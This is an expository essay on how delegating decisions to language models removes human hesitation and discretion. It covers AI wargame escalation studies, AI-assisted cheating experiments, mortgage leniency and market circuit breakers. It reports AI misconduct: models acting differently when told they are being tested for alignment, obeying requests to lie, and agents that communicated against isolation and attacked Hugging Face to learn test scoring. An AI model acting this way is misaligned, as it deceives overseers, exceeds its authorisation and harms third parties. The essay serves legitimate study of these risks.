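In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put copies of the same language model in charge of eight fictional countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery's earlier finding that heavily computerised wargames led to more nuclear use than games among people, possibly because the computers did not account for human costs.

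Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison with people in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which an American autonomous weapon misfires and kills Chinese sailors. They then had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less.

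When the models wrote out the simulated teams' discussions, the players hardly argued with one another, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Instructions describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy's advisers changed their minds because some of them disagreed for days.

Those models are now old. Payne used newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

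At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and all-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one and only that leader knew it was a mistake. Two of the three all-out wars began this way, when the program escalated GPT-5.2's choice of an extreme action just short of total war. Neither side had someone like Petrov who could tell the other's accident from an attack. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

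GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold to tactical nuclear use in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. The deadline made waiting equivalent to defeat, as the railway timetables may have done in 1914, but it did not shorten the models' time to think, since each turn lasted as long as they needed. Only twelve games had deadlines. Those games also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two influences.

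*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, found models more reluctant. It tested eight models on 151 situations written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because a crisis contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about sixteen turns on average, which gave the two leaders about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. Real choices are not independent, and most models in the benchmark were below 2%, but the calculation shows how two studies can report such different figures without contradicting each other. Models also gave different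 answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions.

### What prompts change

Several experiments show that instructions can easily alter a model's willingness to fight. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small Mistral model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risking retaliation. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked twenty recent models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war under various conditions.

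| Change | What it affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is being tested for alignment with human values (Chupilkin) | Average willingness to start a war, out of 100 | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Asking the model to think through ways to de-escalate before it acts (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Making the model's output less random (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score | 6.4 | 3.3 |
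| Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese rather than English (Touchent) | Unnecessary nuclear launches | 93% | 37% |
| Adding that the state's survival is at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike is possible (Jensen and colleagues) | Nuclear threats or use recommended by DeepSeek's model | – | 8.3 points higher |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature, because adding fewer than fifty words to the prompt more than halved escalation. This request to reflect acted as a kind of built-in hesitation, and nuclear strikes disappeared from those runs. But the simulated countries still ended more hostile than they began. Adding a general summary of research on escalation instead reduced the escalation score by only 8%.

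Chupilkin's result makes the others harder to interpret. All twenty models became less willing to go to war when they were told in a single sentence that someone was testing their values. A government that tests a model's restraint may therefore learn how it behaves in tests rather than in a real crisis. When told this, the models also gave less weight to the chance of victory, but about the same weight to civilian deaths.

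Restraint also differs widely between models. In Touchent's experiment, GPT-5.2 and the models from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and situation. Claude Sonnet hesitated more often when it reasoned in Japanese, and it then tended to mention the harm to people, which the prompt never did. A commander could therefore get a hesitant or a willing adviser by choosing the model, language and wording, whereas human friction never depended so completely on the commander's preference.

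### What a simulated crisis leaves out

The models in these experiments face no personal risk, have no families in the target area, lose no sleep and have no subordinates who might refuse an order. They also receive a tidy description of events, whereas Petrov had to decide whether the reported attack was real.

The rules of a game strongly affect how it ends. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two language models, all eighteen matches played under the early rules ended in nuclear victory. After the designers made ordinary conquest easier, the share fell to 78% of 36 matches. Payne's leaders similarly knew they were in a contest somebody would win, and many games ended when one side was crushed.

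Limited menus of answers remove options that real governments use. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with a "none of the above" option, models rejected the listed answers in 14 of 24 replies about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked about nuclear use directly, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. His experiment had to remove refusal, which is a form of discretion.

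Most of these studies also lack a human comparison. Only Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis to people and models, so the nuclear strikes in Payne's games do not show that human players would have done better under the same rules.

### Could machines judge the evidence better?

A frightened person can misread accurate information. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. A machine unaffected by fear, with authority to contradict the crew, might have saved the airliner.

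Armed forces have begun to act on this idea. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. Supporters point out that AI can take in more information than people and does so without panic.

Judging evidence well can produce hesitation. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. In 10,000 nights it will give about ten false alarms and one real one, so any single alarm is about ten times more likely to be false. A program that used this calculation would treat every alarm as probably false, as Petrov did. But it would need an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm, and there is no record of past nuclear attacks from which to make one. In the tense weeks after the loss of the Korean airliner, somebody might have set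 the figure at 1 in 1,000, and the alarm would then have looked about as likely to be real as false.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational, but it cites a counter-example from James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*. In the Cuban missile crisis, an AI built to assume that its opponents were rational actors might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. The officials learned something useful from their own fear and from sensing that the other side was afraid too.

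Machines also fail in ways that make human doubt necessary. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew could have hesitated, but they had very little time and accepted the computer's judgement. They shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Petrov hesitated partly because he knew his system was new and unreliable. If warning systems improve until they are almost always right, operators will have less reason to question them when they are wrong.

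### Policies on human control of nuclear weapons

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea have not.

The American commitment is the most detailed. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the government's statement of nuclear policy, said that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar statements that year. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such agreement between the two countries, and it was a shared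 statement rather than a treaty.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such assurances, and suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Under a 2022 North Korean law, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

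The usual precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, known as the "dead hand", completed in the mid-1980s. It was built to launch a retaliatory strike if nuclear explosions had hit the country and the leadership had stopped responding, though by most accounts a few officers in a deep bunker still had to give the final order. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, and that this was part of its purpose. A leader who was unsure about a warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if he was killed.

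The American promise covers information as well as the final order, but most of the others cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. They would allow an AI system to detect a launch, judge whether it was real and recommend a reply. None of them sets a minimum time for the decision, so a president who had five minutes to accept or reject a machine's warning would still count as a human in control.

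## Discretion: agents who refuse or soften their instructions

Stanislav Petrov hesitated because he doubted the warning on his screen. Other people accept the facts but still depart from an instruction because it seems harsh, pointless or wrong. For example, a bank clerk might let a customer pay a week late, or a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd might aim over its head. Like hesitation, this discretion can weaken a spreading reaction.

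### Why instructions leave gaps

Nobody can write an instruction that covers every case. If a decision about a loan depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the borrower, there are 1,024 combinations, and with twenty facts there are more than a million. A manual can deal with the common ones, but whoever does the work has to decide the rest.

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of people in this position. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public on a government's behalf. They typically have too many cases, too little time and conflicting goals, so they develop routines to manage the work. Lipsky argued that these routines become the policy the public actually experiences. A legislature may set a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, but if officers stop nobody below 75, drivers soon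 treat 75 as the limit.

Some rules work only because people normally use their discretion to bend them, as employees show when they "work to rule", a form of protest in which they follow every regulation exactly. In July 1968, American air traffic controllers began to keep aircraft as far apart as the official standards required, and long delays followed. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes Parisian taxi drivers who could bring traffic to a halt by obeying the entire highway code.

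Few people would want a software agent that always worked to rule, following its instructions literally, so developers train language models to work out what the user means. The agents in the argument about friction are faithful in the sense that they serve their principal's wishes even where the instructions are incomplete.

Instructions still leave some cases unclear when an automated agent replaces a human clerk. The clerk decides such cases partly by asking what the employer would want, and partly out of sympathy for the customer, fear of blame or a wish to go home on time. An agent trained to please its principal considers only what the principal would want, unless its developer adds other considerations.

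### Lenient lenders after 2007

The American housing crash makes it possible to measure the effects of leniency in a crisis. When a borrower stops paying, the lender can foreclose, meaning take the house and sell it, or ease the terms of the loan. Foreclosure also harms neighbours, who have no part in the decision. *Forced Sales and House Prices* (Campbell, Giglio and Pathak, 2011) uses sales records from Massachusetts to estimate that a foreclosure lowers the price of a house about 80 metres away by about 1%. Lower prices leave more owners owing more than their homes are worth, and some of them stop paying too. A lender that eases a loan weakens this feedback, but is not rewarded for the neighbours' gains.

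Banks owned some of the loans and could treat those borrowers as they liked. Investors owned many of the others through securitisation, in which a bank sells thousands of loans as a single pool. A company called a servicer collects the payments and deals with late payers for the investors, under a contract that limits what it may do. If these contracts prevented leniency, borrowers should have lost their homes more often when investors owned their loans.

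Piskorski, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Securitization and Distressed Loan Renegotiation*, found that among borrowers who had fallen seriously behind, the foreclosure rate was 3 to 7 percentage points lower if a bank still owned the loan than if it had been sold to investors, a relative reduction of 13% to 32%. Banks might have kept the better loans, so the economists also used a clause in many sales contracts that required the original lender to buy a loan back if the borrower missed payments within the first few months. The loan of a borrower who fell behind just before the deadline therefore ended up with a bank, while the loan of one who fell behind just after it stayed with the investors. The two groups differed little otherwise, and the bank's borrowers again lost their homes less often.

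A borrower can also escape foreclosure without leniency, for example by selling the house. Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Securitization in Mortgage Renegotiation*, therefore looked directly at what lenders did, using records that covered more than 60% of the American mortgage market. They compared bank-owned and investor-owned loans handled by the same servicer. The bank-owned loans were 4.2 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to be renegotiated, or 26% to 36% in relative terms. Borrowers whose bank had eased their terms were less likely to default again. This is close to a direct test of discretion, because the same company behaved differently depending on whose loan it was handling.

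Adelino, Gerardi and Willen (2013) disagree. In *Why Don't Lenders Renegotiate More Home Mortgages?*, they followed seriously overdue loans and counted how many were given easier terms. In an early version of the paper, they found that lenders had reduced the payments on only about 3% of these loans, with little difference between banks' loans and investors' loans. They argue that lenders rarely renegotiate because leniency is often unprofitable. About 30% of the borrowers caught up without any help, and between 30% and 45% of those who got help were seriously behind again within six months.

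Leniency can save a lender much less than the gap between the cost of a foreclosure and the cost of easing a loan, because some borrowers would catch up without help and others lose their homes despite it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 borrowers fall behind, that easing a loan costs the lender $40,000, and that a foreclosure costs it $70,000, a gap of $30,000. If 30 of the borrowers would catch up anyway, a lender that helps nobody forecloses on the other 70 and loses $4.9 million. A lender that helps everybody spends $1.2 million on those 30 and $1.68 million on 42 who needed help and keep paying. It also loses $1.96 million on 28 who lose their homes regardless. Its total is $4.84 million, so leniency saves it an average of $600 a loan.

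The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since all of them found that most struggling borrowers got no help. The figures from Agarwal and colleagues imply that lenders renegotiated about 16% of investors' loans and about 21% of the banks' own. A later study, Samuel Kruger's *The Effect of Mortgage Securitization on Foreclosure and Modification* (2018), supports the view that this gap was real. Kruger used the 2007 freeze in the market for securitised loans, which left banks holding loans they had meant to sell, and also found that lenders foreclosed on more of the investors' loans and eased the terms of fewer. The loss of discretion probably made the crisis somewhat worse but explains only a small part of the foreclosures.

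It is also doubtful that the servicers were faithful agents. A review of subprime contracts by the legal scholar John Hunt found that outright bans on easing loan terms were rare. Servicers could recover many of their costs after a foreclosure, but nobody paid for the staff time needed to ease a loan. Some investors would probably have preferred more leniency. To that extent, the servicers were following their own interests, and the evidence shows harm done by agents whose pay rewarded the wrong choice as well as by obedient agents.

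People elsewhere in the system varied just as widely. In October 2008 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, which includes Chicago, announced that his deputies would stop carrying out evictions after foreclosures. Many of the people they evicted were tenants who had paid their rent and did not know that their landlord had defaulted. An association of Illinois bankers accused him of vigilantism. He resumed evictions within weeks, after the courts introduced protections for tenants. By contrast, an employee of the lender GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking most of their contents. A human signer could have noticed mistakes, but the volume of work left him almost no discretion.

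### Instructions to cheat

An agent's discretion matters most when the principal asks for something wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and machines respond to such requests and examines how the form of the request affects what people ask for.

In their basic test, participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported each result, and earned the reported number in cents. Lying was easy, but it could earn them at most 25 extra cents, because everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35.

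Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a two, report a six". They could choose a set of honest, somewhat dishonest or entirely dishonest example reports for the program to learn from. Or they could set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

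| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants. More people asked for a lie the less exactly they had to spell it out. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of ordering a lie. Someone who writes "report a six" has plainly ordered one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. Lipsky describes gaps in instructions as giving the agent room for judgement, but here a gap let the principal avoid thinking about the lie.

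The last figure probably exaggerates the difference, because participants counted as honest only if they set the dial to the most accurate of its seven positions. Those one notch away counted as partial cheats, though some people may dislike extreme settings. But the main pattern also held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls.

Commercial systems already take vague instructions like this. Köbis and colleagues cite a ride-hailing company whose software, told to maximise profit, urged drivers to move around to create artificial shortages and push up fares. This could have happened without anyone ordering a shortage.

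In a further experiment, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. They asked both for about the same amount of cheating. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, and the researchers paid them to follow their instructions. Both kinds of agent nearly always obeyed a request to be honest. When the principal wanted every roll reported as a six, about half of the human agents refused despite the payment. Three language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied 98% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

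The team repeated the test with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied less often than in the first test, but still carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents fully obeyed between 25% and 40% of such instructions.

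In the dice game, 55 of the 390 principals, or about 14 in every 100, instructed the machine to cheat as much as possible. At the rates above, human agents would carry out between three and six of those 14 instructions, while the better-known models would carry out nearly all of them. The principals are equally dishonest in both cases, so the difference comes from the human agents who would have refused.

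Developers can restore some of this resistance. Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting the die, and placed each either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the principal's message. The flat ban at the end of the message worked best. This is awkward in practice because somebody would have to write a separate ban for each kind of misconduct and attach it to the requests of people who want to cheat. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded to every warning, while the newer three mostly went on cheating unless they received the flat ban. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

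Principals may also prefer agents who don't object. When participants could choose an agent on the basis of its past reports, they favoured dishonest ones, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. People do the same when hiring other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could either share money with a stranger themselves or appoint somebody to do it. They tended to appoint the people who gave least. Agents can keep using discretion more easily when the principal cannot see it or has nobody else to hire.

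These experiments support the premise that delegation to machines removes discretion, but what the human agents refused to do was lie. A stockbroker whose client wants to sell during a panic isn't being asked to lie, and a bank clerk has no moral reason to hold back a withdrawal. The dice game also has no feedback, since one person's cheating doesn't affect whether others cheat. The results fit best where one side's misconduct sets off another's, as when a company feels obliged to match a rival's false advertising.

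### How people use their discretion

Human agents refuse less often under pressure. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that, and 26 of the 40 continued to the highest level. By contrast, the agents in the dice game worked at home on a screen, with no authority figure present.

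People may use their discretion unfairly. In Florida the fine for speeding jumps once a driver is ten miles an hour over the limit, and highway patrol officers often record nine for drivers who were going faster. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found that officers gave this discount to white drivers more often than to Black and Hispanic drivers. They estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. Ticketing by camera, strictly by measured speed, would have led to higher fines on average but the same fine for the same speed.

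Corrupt officials also sell their discretion. In an experiment on driving licences in Delhi, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2007) offered some applicants a bonus for getting a licence quickly. Those applicants were more likely to make illegal payments, and more likely to get a licence without knowing how to drive. The payments went through hired go-betweens who could arrange for an applicant to skip the driving test.

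Well-meant leniency can let a problem grow. During the 1980s, American regulators allowed many insolvent savings and loan associations to stay open in the hope that they would recover. Some of these associations took bigger risks to win back their losses, and their depositors had no reason to leave because their money was insured. The eventual cost to taxpayers rose.

### Deciding in advance

The experiments on cheating suggest that people behave worse through a machine than in person, but other experiments have found the opposite. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) reported in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* that people program self-driving vehicles to be more cooperative than they would be if driving themselves. They attribute this to the selfish, short-term reward being less prominent in people's minds when they write a program than when they choose on the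 spot. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game about a shared danger. Six players each receive 40 units of money and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120 units, everybody keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everybody loses it. The game resembles climate policy, in which countries pay now to avoid a later loss.

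If all six players give 2 units every round, the group just reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player has only a one in ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. A player does best by giving nothing while the others make up the difference, so a group can fail even though every player wants it to succeed.

The researchers compared groups playing in four ways.

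| Who made the contributions | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six agents, each picked by a participant from a choice of five | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents, each set up by a participant | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Participants who had to pick an agent seldom chose the one that never contributed. Most said afterwards that they had wanted the group to succeed. In the mixed groups, where people played alongside agents rather than through them, there was almost no improvement.

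In total, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. With so few groups, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in five even if delegation made no difference. The comparison group also came from an earlier experiment, as Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) explain in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, a preliminary version of the same paper.

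A larger study had less favourable results. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, had 460 people play in 115 groups of four, with a target of 80. A group that missed the target now had a 50% chance of losing everything, so a player could expect 20 on average whether everyone paid a fair share or nobody paid anything. Participants either played directly or programmed an agent. An agent could respond to what the others had given in the previous round and switch to a second strategy once the account reached a certain level, but its owner could not step in during the game.

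In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups playing directly reached the target, against 42 of the 71 groups that delegated. The gap came mainly from a version in which players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, where 91% of the groups playing directly succeeded and around half of those using agents did. When the only options were 0, 2 and 4, the groups with agents gave more money in total but succeeded about as often.

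The agents contributed enough on average, but their groups often ended well above or below the target. People who can see that the account is three units short with one round left can make up the difference without discussing it. This ability to adjust is also a form of discretion, and the agents' owners gave it up when the game began.

Delegation did help groups recover from failure. After the first game, the researchers surprised everyone with a second game and let the owners reprogram their agents. Owners whose groups had failed raised their contributions considerably. Groups that had failed while playing directly tended to give less the second time, though there were only seven such groups. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that owners may have read a low contribution as a programming mistake, whereas people playing directly saw it as a betrayal. They also suggest that owners may have been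 calmer, because they were making a plan and did not have to react immediately to an insult.

Deciding beforehand may add deliberation in a second way. A player who acts round by round can put off deciding how much to give in total, but someone who programs an agent has to decide at the start and imagine what the others might do. Domingos and colleagues similarly argue that people who set out their decisions in advance have to think about what they want. The plan then works as a commitment, because the agent's owner can't abandon it in a moment of anger or greed.

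Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention an earlier study by de Melo and others, in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent. People also behaved more fairly when they had no agent and just stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation. If this is right, the increase in fairness comes from planning and does not require a machine.

An owner who tells one of the language model agents now in development to "look after my savings" has not thought about what it should do in a bank run. The agent will decide during the run, in seconds, based on whatever it is reading. To get the benefit found in the experiments, the owner would have to decide beforehand, for example by instructing the agent to leave insured deposits where they are. Fast agents can easily carry out such instructions, but owners still have to write them.

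A plan made calmly can also be a bad one. Sensible people adopted the portfolio insurance of 1987 and the mobilisation timetables of 1914 in advance, but they had thought hard about their own side's losses and much less about what would happen if everyone carried out similar plans at once. In the game with the common account, by contrast, participants learned about the shared danger first.

### What later reviews add

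*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), an article on the study of societies that contain both people and AI, reviews this work. It accepts that delegation can work as a commitment and raise cooperation, but lists several difficulties. Rewards are more unequal within groups that delegate, which may explain why most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. People also cooperate less with machines than with other people, and some set out to exploit the machines. An agent that always cooperates may therefore attract people who take advantage of it, which would give its owner reason to make it less generous.

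The effect of delegation depends heavily on context. In negotiation experiments, Fernández Domingos and colleagues note, people have tended to design agents that bargain more selfishly than they do themselves face to face. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that delegation encourages helpful behaviour under some conditions and dishonesty under others. The experiments described here suggest one reason. In the game with the common account, everyone could see that the group would suffer if it fell short, while in the dice game the only visible consequence of cheating was a slightly larger payment.

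The type of automation matters as well. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had pairs of people drive small robotic cars by remote control towards each other on a narrow road, where one had to give way. With automatic braking, drivers still had to settle between themselves who should go first, and they gave way more readily. Automatic steering took that decision away from them by moving the car aside. Those drivers never developed the habit of taking turns, even after the researchers switched the steering off.

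### Agents that do more than they are told

Current AI agents are not perfectly faithful, unlike the agents in the argument. In the tax experiment, the models did not carry out about four in ten of the requests to declare no income, even without an added warning. Developers train models to refuse some requests, which gives the models a limited kind of discretion.

Automated agents can share the same discretion far more widely than people do. A sheriff who refuses to carry out an eviction affects one county, and another sheriff may decide differently. Copies of a single model will tend to refuse the same requests for millions of owners. If that model were reluctant to sell during a panic, it could steady a market more effectively than many cautious brokers, but if it were reluctant to buy, the market could lose many of its buyers at once, as American share markets did in May 2010. The developer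 can also remove the reluctance for everyone in one update.

Agents may also go beyond their instructions and act more drastically than anyone wanted. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents, left to pursue profit, traded on inside information without being told to. In a far larger case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, though OpenAI had not ordered the attack.

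In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

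In the language of delegation games this was a failure of control, so it lies outside the argument about faithful agents. But it weakens one possible reply to that argument, which is that imperfect obedience will restore the friction that delegation removes. A tired clerk or frightened officer who departs from an order often does less than it requires, because that is easier and safer. The agents at OpenAI faced no risk of arrest or dismissal, and going beyond their instructions seemed to help them do well in the test they had been given.

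About 500 agents took no part in the attack. Some may have declined, and others may have been busy or never seen the plan, but their absence did not stop the rest. If the plan had involved 700 human employees, someone who disapproved of it or feared losing their job would probably have told a manager. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

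## Delays and halts built in by rule

The most obvious way to replace the slowness that fast agents remove is to impose a delay by rule, in the form of a pause, limit or approval step. Like human slowness, a delay helps only if something useful happens while it lasts, and the rule must not strengthen the reaction it is meant to slow. Some rules probably have, because people hurried to act before the rule could stop them.

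### Market-wide halts

A market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, stops all share trading when an index moves by a set percentage in a day. American exchanges adopted halts after the crash of October 1987. They now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, stop it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Investors can use the time to check the news, raise cash and place buy orders. The exchanges halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index never fell far enough to trigger the 13% halt, but on three of those days it finished lower than it had been when trading stopped.

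China introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016. Exchanges in Shanghai and Shenzhen had to stop trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by more than 7% (Bank of Finland research institute, BOFIT, 2016). On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index reached the 5% limit at about 13:13 (CFA Institute, *China's Circuit Breaker*, 2016). Soon after trading resumed, prices fell to the 7% limit and the market closed.

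Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports that the first halt on Thursday 7 January came at 9:42, twelve minutes after opening. Trading could resume at 9:57, but by 9:58 the Chinese market had closed for the day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said the halts had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. After a first halt, the Chinese index had to fall only two more percentage points to reach the next limit, compared with six for an American index.

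An approaching trading halt can prompt selling that makes the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a shareholder must sell today to repay a loan and will lose $500 if she can't. In the morning, she thinks there is a 1% chance that the market will close early, so waiting for a better price costs her $5 on average. After the first halt, she puts the chance at 50%, so waiting costs her $250 on average. She and others in her position sell at once, which makes an early closure more likely.

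*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices swing more widely and trading surges as prices approach the limit that triggers a halt, making a halt more likely. The economists' analysis of market data supported these predictions. In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall. In an MIT Sloan article, Chen asked whether American exchanges had needed so many halts during a shock as serious as the one in 2020.

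The Chinese evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their individual price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling became six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. But other researchers found no magnet effect in intraday data. Shares fell by more than 5% again on 11 January, after the rule had been dropped, which supports the regulator's claim that something else was driving the slump.

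Investors may have learned from the first halt. The market took over two hours of trading to fall 5% on Monday, but only twelve minutes on Thursday. Bad news about the Chinese currency could explain part of the difference, but by Thursday investors also knew that a second halt would leave them unable to sell until the next day.

Wider gaps between the limits would leave more room for prices to recover. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering the halt when prices swing too much, instead of when they reach a fixed level. In its model, this trigger weakens the magnet effect, though traders could learn to anticipate it too.

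### Price bands

A price band limits how far a single share or contract can trade from a recent price, and the exchange rejects trades outside the band. In the American version, introduced after the Flash Crash, trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening set off nearly 1,300 automatic trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and dealers normally kept a fund's price in line with the shares it owned. Because each share was paused separately, dealers were missing some of the prices they needed to value the funds, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

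### Order delays and timed auctions

Some exchanges delay orders for much shorter times. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This lets the exchange update certain prices before faster traders can take advantage of old ones. The delay does nothing to slow a panic, since it is far too short for anyone to reconsider an order and would hardly affect most trading programs.

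The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in 2015. Most exchanges match orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is slightly faster gets the trade. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at 100 and news raises its value to 101. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while ten fast traders try to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, one of the traders buys at the old price ten times out of eleven.

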